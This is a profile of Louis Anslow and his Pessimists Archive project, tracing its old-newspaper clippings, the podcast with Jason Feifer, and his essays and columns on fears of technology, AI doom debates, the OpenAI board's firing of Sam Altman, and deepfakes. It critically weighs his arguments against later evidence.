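# Louis Anslow: curator of Pessimists Archive and writer on fears of new technology

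## From a Twitter feed of old newspaper clippings to a podcast, to 2021

Louis Anslow is a writer and designer who runs Pessimists Archive, a collection of old newspaper and magazine reports in which people feared things that were then new. The collection began as a Twitter feed and gained a podcast in 2016. It now also has a website and a newsletter, where it was still publishing Anslow's essays in November 2026. Its basic item is the clipping, an image or quotation from an old page. One clipping comes from the New York Times of 1878, which complained that "Mr. Edison has invented too many things" a year before Edison perfected the light bulb. Pessimists Archive later had a voice actor read the whole article aloud over the crackle of an old record. It also shared a full-page editorial from 1906 in which a St. Louis newspaper warned of chauffeur's wrist, typewriter back and telephone ear,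 ailments it blamed on new inventions.

The About page of Pessimists Archive describes its subject as the history of "technophobia and moral panics". Technophobia is fear or dislike of technology, especially new technology. A moral panic is a burst of public alarm that exaggerates how much something threatens society, so using the term requires some judgment of how much harm followed.

According to the same page, the collection exists because the best cure for fear of the new is "looking back at fear of the old". Doing so is meant to let people argue about today's technologies without panic or "incumbent protectionism", roughly the habit among established trades and companies of talking up the dangers of whatever competes with them.

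That slogan was in use by October 2017, when a user of the discussion site MetaFilter headed a post recommending the podcast with it. In a reply under MetaFilter's *The best antidote to fear of the new is looking back* (2017), one user objected that horseless carriages really are frightening because they kill people, damage the planet and have made cities worse. Twenty other users marked the reply as a favorite. The objection is fair and applies to much of what Anslow collects. An old fear looks silly when the feared thing turned out to be harmless, as the umbrella did. Cars are a harder case, and readers can't tell from a clipping alone whether the thing feared turned out to be harmless.

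Little is on record about how the feed started, and the date of the first post and Anslow's reasons for starting it remain unclear. Anslow has discussed the project in recorded interviews, among them Tracinski's *Luddite Populism* and McBride's *Meet the 7 deadly cynics that kill tech*, but the fullest account of the early years comes from Jason Feifer, the magazine editor who became Anslow's partner in the podcast. Feifer remembered coming across the feed in about 2016. By May 2016, Anslow was also using old clippings in a longer form.

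### The essay on robots and jobs

That month the history site Timeline published "Robots have been about to take all the jobs for more than 200 years". The blog Past Speaks, in *Fears of Technological Unemployment* (2016), credited the piece to Anslow and quoted its opening, which starts with the Luddites, the English textile workers who began smashing machines in 1811, and moves on to the economist John Maynard Keynes in the 1930s. Seven years later, on March 22, 2023, Pessimists Archive sent out "Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years", under the joint byline of Anslow and the project. It covers a shorter span, from the 1920s onward, and announced a series called REDUNDANT that would give each of the last ten decades its own post. Much of its effect is visual, and The Dangerous Economist, which reposted excerpts in *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100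 Years* (2023), told readers to click through for the pictures of scary headlines.

The 2023 Pessimists Archive essay shows how Anslow works. It goes through the century in order, with a few clippings and a sentence or two of context for each decade or pair of decades. In 1922 Raymond Fosdick of the Rockefeller Foundation asked the graduating class at Wellesley College whether education could "run fast enough" for people to beat the machines. Around the same time, the New York Times reviewed a book under the headline "Will Machines Devour Man?", with a drawing of somebody going into a sausage maker. By the end of the decade the paper was printing charts and blaming automation for "idle hands". Portside's *The Future of Work, a History* dates the "idle hands" article to February 26, 1928, more than a year before the Wall Street crash.

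The Depression then seemed to prove the pessimists right. Einstein blamed machines for the distress of the times, and Keynes wrote of a new disease, "technological unemployment". Musicians were visibly losing work to recorded sound. Anslow contrasts this with an article by Henry Ford, who claimed that 100 new jobs appeared for every one that a machine took and opposed a tax on automation. In 1940, MIT president Karl Compton argued publicly with Franklin Roosevelt over machines and jobs, and Senator Joseph O'Mahoney proposed such a tax.

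The same fears recurred in later decades. President Eisenhower said in 1955 that they had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". Within a few years The Nation was calling a short slump the "Automation Depression", and Kennedy's labor secretary was warning of workers on a "slag heap". The management writer Peter Drucker answered, much as Ford had, that automation creates more jobs than it destroys. In the 1980s The New York Times announced in a headline that a robot was after the reader's job. Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work* in 1995, and Anslow replies that the United States had just posted its best employment numbers since the 1960s. The essay ends with self-driving trucks, Andrew Yang's campaign for a basic income, generative AI, and Bill Gates's proposals for a robot tax in the 2010s and again in the 2020s.

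Read in this order, the clippings show the same fear recurring, along with the same reassurances and even the same tax. But Anslow's conclusion is more modest than the essay's title. He accepts that technology takes jobs, and says the real argument is over how fast it takes them and how many it creates. He suggests that the gloomy side always sounds more convincing because it's easy to picture a person losing a job to a machine and hard to picture a job that doesn't exist yet.

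The clippings show that serious people repeatedly predicted mass unemployment from machines, and that a century later most people who wanted work in the United States had it. Anyone who makes the prediction again should therefore explain what has changed. The clippings are weaker evidence on whether each warning was wrong in its own day. The musicians did lose work, as the essay says. Taking a quotation out of context can also change its meaning. The Keynes line comes from *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where Keynes went on to call technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment", a view closer to Ford's and Drucker's than to the alarmists'. Because Anslow looked for fears of automation, the essay can't show what share of fears about new things in general came true.

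One reader commented under the essay with a different objection, that machines are now automating human thought, which leaves people with nothing to move on to. The reader wrote that the only precedent was the car's replacement of the horse, and "We're the horse now." Feifer had given a standard answer to "this time is different" in Pessimists Archive's 2020 podcast episode on election interference. He said that people judge a technology against what they had before, so a four-page newspaper with six-week-old news from Europe once felt as overwhelming as Twitter does now. That is a good reply to someone who says a new technology is faster or more absorbing than the old one, but it doesn't really address the reader's concern, which is whether people will have any work left that a machine can't do. Past cases can't settle that question, because the reader is claiming that this case is unlike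 them.

### The podcast with Jason Feifer

Feifer described how the podcast began in an interview with Nathan Barry (2021), *Jason Feifer*, recorded on April 5 and posted that May. Around 2016, Feifer was an editor at the business magazine Fast Company, digging through old archives and writing about why the same fears repeat. Feifer then came across a Twitter feed doing the same thing, with clippings about how addictive radio was. Feifer said the feed felt like something "I made", despite not having made it. Feifer messaged the feed without knowing who ran it, Anslow answered, and the two decided to make a podcast. Neither knew how, though Feifer had a background in media. The first two episodes took three months each.

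Product Hunt's *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast* lists an episode about the Walkman in September 2016, with Anslow as its maker. If that was the first episode, the two were working together by about June, within weeks of the Timeline essay.

From then on, Anslow ran the feed and Feifer ran the podcast. Wade (2017), in *Pessimist Archive Podcast*, counted only nine episodes after about a year, each roughly half an hour long, and noted that the feed supplied accompanying details. By 2021, Feifer was describing episodes with 9,000-word scripts and about 50 separate pieces of audio, with actors reading the old newspaper clippings.

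The podcast's longer format left room for explanation, which a clipping on Twitter mostly lacks. In *Pessimists Archive Podcaster Jason Feifer Debunks Past Panics About Elevators*, Feifer told Gillespie about a debate that ran through the 1930s and 1940s over whether an elevator was a room or a form of transport. It mattered because a man took off his hat to a woman in a room, but not on a train. Feifer also described doctors of the 1800s who thought that novels drained women's limited energy. He wondered whether the medical worry was sincere or whether people disliked the wider world that novels opened to women.

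In the episode on election interference, Feifer used old clippings to refute a claim by the technology critic Tristan Harris, who had said in the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* that nobody got upset when the bicycle showed up. Feifer cited headlines from around 1900, including "do bicycles increase selfishness?" and one that blamed bicycles for insanity in the young. He also gave radio as an example of a technology that optimists had misjudged. He quoted magazines from 1928 that expected radio to strengthen democracy, then a 1936 New York Times story about propaganda crossing Europe's borders, and said that Europe had been right to worry about Hitler's use of the medium.

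By 2020 the podcast averaged about 50,000 listeners an episode, according to Timber's *The Growth of Pessimists Archive, with Jason Feifer*. HackerNoon's *Pessimists Archive* (2020) gives the same number, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Timber, a publication for podcasters, wrote that page too. Its writer also disclosed having worked for Feifer as a contributor at Fast Company. Feifer cared more about who was listening than how many. He told Barry that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had emailed years into the show's run to call it a favorite podcast and ask when the book was coming.

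Feifer said that the show made some money from advertising, though not enough for the work involved, and that a foundation "came to me and started throwing money at me". The interview doesn't name the foundation, but it was probably the Charles Koch Institute, a free-market nonprofit founded by the industrialist Charles Koch. The credits of the 2020 election episode list the institute as a source of part of the show's support and include an invitation for proposals from people who "focus on embracing innovation". The connection may be older. TechFreedom's *Seeing the Silver Lining in the Current Techlash* (2019), the notes to an interview with the institute's director of technology policy, recommended the podcast alongside the institute's own work. The amount of funding is not public. The old headlines are real regardless of who funded the show, but listeners had reason to know about the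 institute's support, which was disclosed in the credits, because the institute had a position on how governments should treat technology.

Feifer also hired a consulting firm, Pen Name, to find the show a bigger audience. The firm started by interviewing existing listeners and reported two findings that Feifer had not expected. The show's name made people think it was pessimistic, so when fans recommended it to friends, the friends wouldn't listen. The fans also did not think of it as a history show. They listened because it made them feel more resilient about the future, which Feifer compared to self-help.

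Feifer renamed the podcast Build for Tomorrow between its election episode in 2020 and the Barry interview in April 2021. The renamed show mixed more advice for the present in with the history. In a notice to listeners, *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?*, Feifer explained that an optimistic show needed a name to match, and that the Pessimists Archive social media feeds would keep theirs. Feifer then sold Penguin Random House a book based largely on the podcast's research, and told Barry that a book called Pessimists Archive would not have sold.

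The name change also ended the partnership between Feifer and Anslow. Feifer had expected the change to affect their relationship. He told Barry that the arrangement ended for "mutually agreed upon reasons", which he did not specify, and that the two were now "separate entities". No account from Anslow is known. Feifer took the show, and Anslow kept the feed, the name and a weekly newsletter that had started by 2020.

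### Founder, curator or co-host

Sources describe Anslow's role differently. The most common word is "curator", which appears in the speaker biography on Devcon's *Louis Anslow* ("writer, designer and curator") and in the contributor notes on Big Think's *Louis Anslow* and The Daily Beast's *Louis Anslow*. The Daily Beast has "technologist" in place of "designer". Tracinski adds "creator", and McBride uses both "creator" and "founder". The newsletter itself has used "Founder and Curator". Freethink's *Louis Anslow* uses "author", which fits only partly, because Anslow writes the essays but the articles they accompany are by other people.

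Anslow can accurately be called the founder of the Twitter feed and the archive that grew from it. Feifer's account supports this, and Feifer had no obvious reason to give away credit. It is also reasonable to say that Anslow co-founded the podcast with Feifer. Neither had made one before, they decided on it together, and the credits in 2020 included the line "Pessimists Archive is me and Louis Anslow". But it is not reasonable to say that the two co-founded Pessimists Archive, which existed before they met. HackerNoon calls Anslow a "co-host", which looks like a mistake, since according to Timber's own article Feifer writes, produces and hosts the show.

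The press more often made the opposite mistake and left Anslow out. Gillespie's interview presents Feifer alone. The American Scholar's *Pessimists and Progress* credits the show to "a lone podcaster", and SHCY, a society for historians of childhood, names Feifer and two other contributors as its creators. Listeners heard Feifer's voice, but the Twitter feed carried only the project's name, and Feifer himself had to write to it to find out who ran it.

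None of these biographies mentions where Anslow studied or trained, any job before Pessimists Archive, or what Anslow has designed. The only other role on record is "Founder of Newtrust", which appears without explanation beside Anslow's name on the Product Hunt page.

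## The newsletter and the opinion columns on AI, 2021 to 2024

### From round-ups to signed essays

After the split with Feifer, the newsletter became the main place to read Anslow at length, but in 2021 most issues were still round-ups of a handful of clippings under emoji headings, with a sentence or two on each, plus the week's top tweet. Pessimists Archive's *Exclusively Fanatics (1857)* paired news of medical workers refusing pandemic measures with a 1918 report that police had arrested 106 people, including two doctors, for not wearing masks. Pessimists Archive's *Space Race About-Face* mentioned that one clipping had reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and brought in 18,000 visits.

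Some posts were a single clipping. On August 21, 2021, Pessimists Archive sent out a North Dakota headline from 1987 about students fleeing computer courses as the "fad fades". The byline gave only the project's name. After a later break, the newsletter resumed in 2022 with merchandise for sale made from favorite clippings, including a mouse mat and a luggage tag.

In 2023 the newsletter's posts grew longer and kept to one subject, and Anslow began signing them. The March essay about robots and jobs carried both his name and the project's, and by June his name appeared alone. In 2024 Pessimists Archive reported having "tens of thousands of subscribers".

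AI became a main subject for Anslow a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It suited his work on past fears of technology, because people had long warned about thinking machines and prominent researchers were now warning that AI posed an existential risk, meaning a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

### Butler, Wiener and Ehrlich

The oldest warning about AI that Anslow found is a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler, which the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on June 13, 1863, according to the edition of Butler's *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*. Butler applied Darwin's theory to machinery, reasoned that people were breeding their own successors, and urged that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them". Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)*, online by March 9, 2023,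 reprints the letter in full and compares Butler with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argues that superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone.

The post's introduction calls the successors Butler foresaw "hostile creatures". But Butler expected the machines to "treat us kindly", because they would depend on human labor, and thought people might live better as their domestic animals than they did in 1863. The letter is partly a joke, with a passage about steam engines mating, but it makes a serious complaint about servitude. More people tended machines every day, and if they could no longer give the machines up, they were already enslaved. This fear differs from Yudkowsky's, and it's much less clear that it was wrong. One reader commented that many people now work and even socialize through a machine. Others have used the letter to support people who warn about AI. TechSpot called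 it prescient after Peter Wildeford, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shared it in January 2025 as evidence that the question of pausing AI is over 161 years old.

On June 3, 2023, Pessimists Archive followed with "The Original AI Doomer: Dr. Norbert Wiener". ("AI doomer" is a dismissive label for people who think AI may cause catastrophe.) Wiener was a mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. In a speech in late 1959, he noted that Butler's prediction had not come true but said things were different now because machines were improving so fast. Newspapers took this seriously because Wiener was an expert. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine "is not a genie" and that nothing comes out of it that people haven't put in.

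Anslow compares Wiener to Yudkowsky and to Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had left Google earlier in 2023 to speak about the risks. He compares Samuel to Yann LeCun, another pioneer, whose reassurances critics dismissed as corporate. The essay ends with the joke that the prophecies failed before, "but this time - like last time - it is different."

The parallel is close, and the essay is fair to Wiener, quoting enough for readers to see his argument. In a 1949 draft for the New York Times, Wiener warned that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask". This is a practical difficulty with instructing powerful machines, and it doesn't go away with time. His prediction of machine dominance also depended on machines becoming far more capable, so the decades when they weren't don't count much against it. A reader made roughly this point in the comments, saying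 that Wiener's generation underestimated how hard the task was and that "we are now" close to it.

The harshest of the 2023 posts is a guest post of March 31, *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (McKenzie, 2023). It compared Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose 1968 book *The Population Bomb* predicted mass starvation. World population more than doubled, but farming became more efficient and the famines didn't come. McKenzie wrote that the scare had, however, contributed to forced sterilization in India and the one-child policy in China. McKenzie expected slowing AI to do similar harm, through deaths that new drugs could have prevented, and asked a good question: by what date would Yudkowsky admit to being wrong if the world hasn't ended?

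Ehrlich's failure doesn't show whether Yudkowsky's argument is sound, but McKenzie also addressed the argument itself. Yudkowsky had compared a fight against superhuman AI to a child playing a chess engine. McKenzie objected that chess is bounded and easy to simulate, so a program can practice against itself millions of times, but it can't practice that way in the real world. A reader replied that this explains why superhuman chess programs came first but doesn't show that more general ones are impossible, since AI was already handling many tasks messier than chess. The reader had the stronger argument, because AI has handled many more such tasks since.

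### The columns in The Daily Beast

Anslow was meanwhile writing for a larger audience at The Daily Beast, an American news and opinion site, which lists ten of his columns between November 2022 and July 2024. In the first three, which are about politics and television, he credited young social media users with helping to beat the Republicans in the 2022 midterms, asked whether Russia had secretly promoted Ron Paul's libertarian movement, and criticized CNN for giving the comedian Bill Maher a prime-time slot.

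From September 2023 on, the columns were about AI or effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it came to see AI as a leading danger. Besides the five columns discussed below, they include an attack on the Pope for warning of a "technological dictatorship" and a report that a charity boosted by the convicted crypto founder Sam Bankman-Fried was selling a $20 million mansion. The columns are rougher in tone than the newsletter and use few clippings, and much of their argument is about living people, their funders and their connections.

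The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* (2023) argues that people who became known for warning about social media turned to AI once it became the bigger story. Its main target is Tristan Harris, whose claim about bicycles Feifer had already rebutted on the podcast. Anslow also names the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the investor Roger McNamee and the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen. He borrows the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan's term "science populists", which refers to gifted storytellers who spin sensational tales around scientific facts.

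The argument that these people changed subject to keep their audience relies on timing, but they could also have done so because AI had changed. Anslow has a stronger argument against a statistic that Harris and Harari used in the New York Times, where they asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half its engineers gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. The figure came from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Anslow pointed out that only around 150 of the 4,271 people contacted, or 3 percent, had answered the question about extinction.

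The small sample was a sound reason for caution in September 2023, but it is no longer a good reason to dismiss the figure, which has held up better than Anslow expected. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, 2,778 researchers responded, and between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most people contacted still didn't reply, and researchers have no special record of forecasting such things. The airplane comparison also remains misleading, because engineers can calculate the risk of a crash from experience with other planes.

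The column also wrongly says that Yudkowsky called for "theoretical nuclear strikes on server farms" in Time magazine. He proposed airstrikes on rogue data centers, as Anslow correctly wrote two months later.

Anslow closes by arguing that precaution can also kill people. Harris had told the broadcaster Glenn Beck that AI would bring enormous benefits on the way to annihilation, and that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth it, even one that could have saved Harris's own mother. In response, Anslow cites the carbon emitted because of opposition to nuclear power, the children harmed by opposition to genetically modified crops, and Ehrlich again. These examples show that refusing a technology can do harm, but not that slowing AI would do more harm than the risk justifies. Harris's conclusion follows if the alternative really is annihilation, which is the point in dispute.

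#### The firing of Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". The following Monday, before Altman got the job back, the Daily Beast published Anslow's explanation. *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI's Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* concludes that the firing "was not about misconduct; it was about ideology". An executive had ruled out malfeasance, so Anslow attributed the firing to the directors' links to effective altruism. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of a British effective altruist charity. Helen Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had reportedly burned a wooden effigy that stood for an AI with bad aims. The interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, had proposed slowing AI development from "a 10 to a two".

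The links were real, but Anslow was guessing at what they had caused. Semafor's *What we've learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* reported at the time that the reasons for the firing were still rumor. Anslow's survey of the board also leaves out Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora, who voted for the firing.

Judging by later evidence, Anslow was wrong to treat the board's complaint about Altman's candor as a pretext. In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusion of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. In October 2025 Sutskever testified about a 52-page memo to the independent directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Fear of AI may still have made some directors more willing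 to act on their distrust.

The column is weakest at the end, where it moves from Toner's job at Georgetown University to Georgetown's financial ties with China and then to the persecution of the Uyghurs, none of which bears on why the board fired Altman.

In *How Isaac Asimov Predicted the OpenAI Drama*, which Human Progress (2023) dates to December 1, the newsletter then linked the same events to "Trends", a story that Asimov wrote at 18. In the story, an entrepreneur builds a rocket to carry the first person into space, a religious movement denounces it, and an employee won over by the movement blows it up to save humanity. The movement later gains power and bans scientific research. Anslow compares the OpenAI board to the saboteur.

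The comparison rests on the same mistake about motive, but the essay's account of where Asimov got the idea for the story is better. As a student, he had a job copying out historical examples of resistance to technology for the sociologist Bernhard Stern. He drew a syllogism from them: all technological changes meet resistance, space travel is a technological change, so space travel will meet resistance. Anslow calls it one "we know well", and it neatly states what Pessimists Archive can establish. By the same reasoning, people will object to AI, but that doesn't show whether they are right to. Anslow also records that Asimov went on to warn about overpopulation in the speech where he told this anecdote, and comments that "no one is immune".

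In between, Anslow wrote a column about Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to start the modern debate on existential risk from AI. The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* reports Bostrom's worry that alarm might grow into a "social stampede" and end in a ban on advanced AI. The headline overstates this, since Bostrom still thought concern about AI was slightly too low. Anslow adds that the risks of superintelligent AI are "purely theoretical and fictional", but a theoretical risk differs from a fictional one because it could still happen. Many of the people building AI still took the risk seriously in September 2026, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported their fear that AI could severely damage or destroy humanity.

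#### Effective altruists in Washington

Anslow's March 2024 Daily Beast column, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, begins with a State Department-funded report that compared AI with nuclear weapons and recommended possible jail time for unauthorized AI development. He presents it as part of a pattern. The Commerce Department was bringing Paul Christiano, a researcher who put the odds of AI doom at about 50 percent, into its new AI Safety Institute, reportedly over staff objections. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organization that had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy, had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was asking witnesses for their "P(Doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity.

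Other reporting supports the basic claim of influence. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* found that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. But "infiltrated" is a loaded word, because many causes in Washington pay for fellows and reports. Anslow also treats contact as proof of belief. He counts one of the State Department report's writers as a fellow traveler partly for posting on LessWrong, an online forum, although that writer denied being an effective altruist. An editor's note corrects the column's account of RAND's part in the executive order.

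Anslow describes the group as believing that AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity", which misstates the usual argument. Wiener's warning in the newsletter is about a capable machine following badly chosen instructions, and such a machine need not be conscious.

The column implied that this influence was growing. Two months later, Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (2024) reported that Silicon Valley had settled on spreading AI quickly. Congress passed no strict AI law that year, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. But in April 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was still covering a fight over the same funders, in which David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. By September, Axios reported that fear was "exploding across politics, AI labs and business".

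#### Deepfakes and elections

Later evidence best supports the last of the ten columns, *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, published in The Daily Beast in July 2024. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. That January, the World Economic Forum had ranked AI-driven misinformation among the biggest short-term threats to the world. The column noted that Taiwan, India, Britain and France had since held elections without serious disruption. The best-known American case, a robocall in which a fake Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote, was the work of a Democratic operative and had no visible effect on turnout.

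Anslow also gave a reason to expect this. Intelligence agencies have had Photoshop for decades and could always have hired impersonators, yet faked media had not been swinging elections. If cost never held governments back, making fakes cheaper matters less.

Two analyses from later in 2024 agree. Carr and Köhler (2024), in *AI-pocalypse Now?*, found that AI disinformation campaigns had been "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". Campaigns in Pakistan, Indonesia and India used AI heavily but mostly openly, for instance to voice messages from jailed candidates. In December, after the American election, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Neither analysis shows how better and cheaper tools affected elections in 2025 and 2026.

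Anslow's further claim, that panic about deepfakes is a bigger threat to truth than deepfakes are, has less evidence behind it. The column cites a survey in which 72 percent of people worried about being fooled, but that doesn't show they had stopped believing true things. A better example is the Republicans who dismissed a real phone call from Biden as AI-generated. That incident depended on deepfakes being possible as well as on people fearing them, so it's hard to blame on the panic alone. The philosophy paper *Deepfakes and Democracy* also rejects the standard prediction about elections, but, unlike Anslow, it concludes that the harm to democracy is more serious than the pessimists think.

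### The bill against fake photographs

On September 24, 2024, two months after the deepfakes column, the Pessimists Archive newsletter published *The 1912 War on Fake Photos*, an essay on the same problem a century earlier. It starts with retouched portraits. By 1897 these had led the New-York Tribune to call the idea that photographs do not lie an "exploded notion". In 1911 tourists in Washington could buy fake pictures of themselves with President Taft. A federal attorney ordered the sales stopped, although no law forbade them. The next year the authorities found such a picture on a fugitive wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win victims' trust.

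The Justice Department drafted a bill, and Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with a stranger, introduced it on July 29, 1912. The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show any "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of a person without their permission. The penalty was up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $31,800 today. A Pennsylvania newspaper praised the bill, but the magazine American Photography called it "indefensible" and warned that it would expose photographers and publishers to endless "blackmailing suits".

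Anslow writes that the bill "appears" never to have reached a vote and died in the Senate. The essay wrongly places Taft's election defeat in the year after the bill, when both were in 1912. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* also prints 1923 instead of 1913 in a side note about a faked picture of Taft on a water buffalo. PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) dates the election correctly and adds that in September 1912 the New-York Tribune ran a comic page of fakes by a photographic firm, with Taft on an elephant, Woodrow Wilson on a donkey and Theodore Roosevelt swimming a river on a moose.

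Anslow concludes that laws on AI-made images should target specific, proven harms. Lodge's bill would have made it a federal crime to edit an object out of an Instagram photo without the consent of everyone in it. It would also have outlawed fake nudes, which were already a problem. A gang in Chicago was selling fake nude pictures of society women in 1891, and another was using "indecent trick photographs" for blackmail in 1905. But nobody cited those cases in the bill's defense. Anslow thinks the bill was too broad because it addressed "more speculative" harms.

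The advice is sensible, but the history supports only part of it. The bill was too broad, but it was not speculative, since a trafficker's fraud had prompted it. Anslow also has no evidence that its breadth stopped it. Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, which is much closer to what the essay recommends. It makes publishing intimate images of people without their consent a crime, including images made with AI.

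This is also one of the few pieces in which the old fear Anslow describes turns out to have been reasonable. In the July column, he asked whether fakes change elections and found that they mostly don't. The September essay is about harm to individuals, and its clippings show fakes hurting people from the 1890s on. Techdirt's reprint, *The 1912 War On Fake Photos* (2024), blurs this distinction by introducing the essay as perspective on "a nearly identical fear", as if the essay were meant to reassure readers.

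### Other outlets and a conference talk

Other sites also published much of this work. Big Think, a popular science and ideas site, published Anslow's writing on the crossword craze that newspapers once condemned and on the belief that chess drove people mad. Freethink, a technology magazine, ran versions of the newsletter essays, including one on Apple computers that the American government once classed as munitions, in which he suggested that today's AI rules may look just as dated. Human Progress, which documents improvements in living standards, reprinted at least six pieces, and Bunk, which collects writing on American history, lists five.

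In November 2024 Anslow also gave a half-hour talk, "The Franklin Fallacy, Why We Misjudge New Technologies", at Devcon, the conference for developers of the Ethereum blockchain. The conference listing has no abstract, and it is unclear what Anslow meant by "Franklin Fallacy".

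## Essays, interviews and current work, 2025 and 2026

### The Guardian essay on Black Mirror

In his Daily Beast columns, Anslow criticized people who warned about AI. In 2025 he turned to fiction that he thinks teaches people to expect the worst from technology. On April 10 the Guardian published his essay "Black Mirror's pessimism porn won't lead us to a better future". Black Mirror is a British television series by Charlie Brooker in which each episode tells a separate story, usually about an invention that ruins somebody's life. Netflix released its seventh season the same day.

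Anslow complains that the series mostly shows one side of technology. He compares it to the myth of Daedalus, who built wings for his son Icarus and watched him fly too close to the sun, and to *Jurassic Park*, in which Dr. Hammond brings back dinosaurs he can't control. He says the series leaves out the lesson of Prometheus, whose gift of fire helped people even though it angered the gods; the end of Pandora's story, in which the box of evils also contains hope; and Asimov's observation that people are prone to fear or resist technology irrationally.

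The myths are less encouraging than Anslow suggests. In the Greek poet Hesiod's version, Zeus sent Pandora to punish people for having fire, and only hope stayed shut inside her jar.

Anslow also returns to his argument that precaution can do harm, with new examples. India, Brazil, Mexico and Thailand, which have 1.8 billion citizens combined, have outlawed vapes but still allow cigarette sales, a policy he calls "better unsafe than sorry". Another example is Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, who leaned toward natural herd immunity and away from vaccines.

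Anslow therefore wants a progressivism that "embraces construction over obstruction" and has its own stories about the future. These stories would show people solving the problems that change brings, rather than depict utopias. They could also include brain implants that help paralyzed people, robot dogs that protect people from landmines, and AI that helps prevent drug-resistant infections. The argument was timely, because a month earlier the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson had published *Abundance*, in which they criticized American liberals for making it too hard to build things.

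Anslow's examples of vapes and vaccines don't show that dystopian television influenced those choices, and some of the choices have other explanations. One reader pointed out that cigarettes are hard to ban now, whereas a government can still stop vapes.

Other readers objected that frightening stories can help people avoid what the stories depict. One said that generations had read George Orwell's *1984*, decided they did not want to live in such a world, and acted accordingly. Another cited Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* (1906), whose descriptions of meatpacking plants helped bring about the Meat Inspection Act. Sinclair was frustrated that readers cared more about the beef than about the workers.

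*The Jungle* is the easier case to verify, but it was about existing factories that inspectors could visit. *1984* is more like Black Mirror, and nobody can measure how much tyranny it prevented. The objection is still a good one, because the essay's title says that pessimism won't lead to a better future, and sometimes it has. Readers also noted that the series has hopeful episodes, such as "San Junipero".

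The best case for Anslow came from a reader who argued that Black Mirror episodes are a biased sample of possible futures, because television needs a compelling story and a technology that works out fine rarely provides one. Yet people treat the series as evidence about what will happen when they ask whether the makers of a new technology have seen it. The reader's argument is right, and a similar criticism applies to Pessimists Archive, which collects fears that mostly came to look silly.

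### What Anslow thinks drives the fears

In an interview with Tracinski about technology fears more generally, Anslow discussed a "scarcity bias" that makes people falsely nostalgic for the past. In Tracinski's summary, this feeds illiberal politics by encouraging "Luddite populism", which is hostile to new technology, on both the left and the right.

Nostalgia is also a recurring subject in the newsletter. In July 2025 Pessimists Archive pointed out that people now associate the Sony Walkman with the good old days of owning their music, although it had opponents when it was new. It is plausible that each new fear seems unprecedented because people forget they once feared the things they now miss, and old clippings are a good way to remind them. Another post that month, about most Americans having opposed the moon landing, fits this explanation less well, because much of the opposition to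 the Apollo program was about its cost rather than fear of technology.

McBride asked Anslow about the "seven deadly cynics", groups that Anslow says hold back every new technology and now threaten AI. They also discussed why people who spread fear never face consequences for being wrong, and why children love technology while elites hate it. In *New Podcast*, McBride lists topics from another, shorter interview, including why elites in English-speaking countries are the most pessimistic about AI, and how coffee caused a moral panic but also helped set off the Enlightenment.

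These accounts explain fear by who is afraid and what they stand to gain or lose. That can be useful, particularly when a trade is trying to keep out a competitor. But the blame falls on populists in one interview and on elites in another. Both may deserve it, but an explanation that can be applied to either group would fit almost any opposition to a technology, including opposition that turns out to be justified.

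Neither host is neutral. McBride co-founded the Rational Optimist Society, addresses readers as "Dear Rational Optimist" and describes the seven groups as "working to kill the future". Tracinski presents Anslow's ideas approvingly.

### Arguing from past panics

Arguments from old fears to new ones usually rely on track records. Feifer (2018) made a cautious version of this argument in the Washington Post while still working with Anslow. Feifer wrote that current fears about screens and social media might turn out to be justified, "but the track record for technological fear-mongering is ...". Feifer based this on years of reading old warnings about "dozens of innovations now taken for granted".

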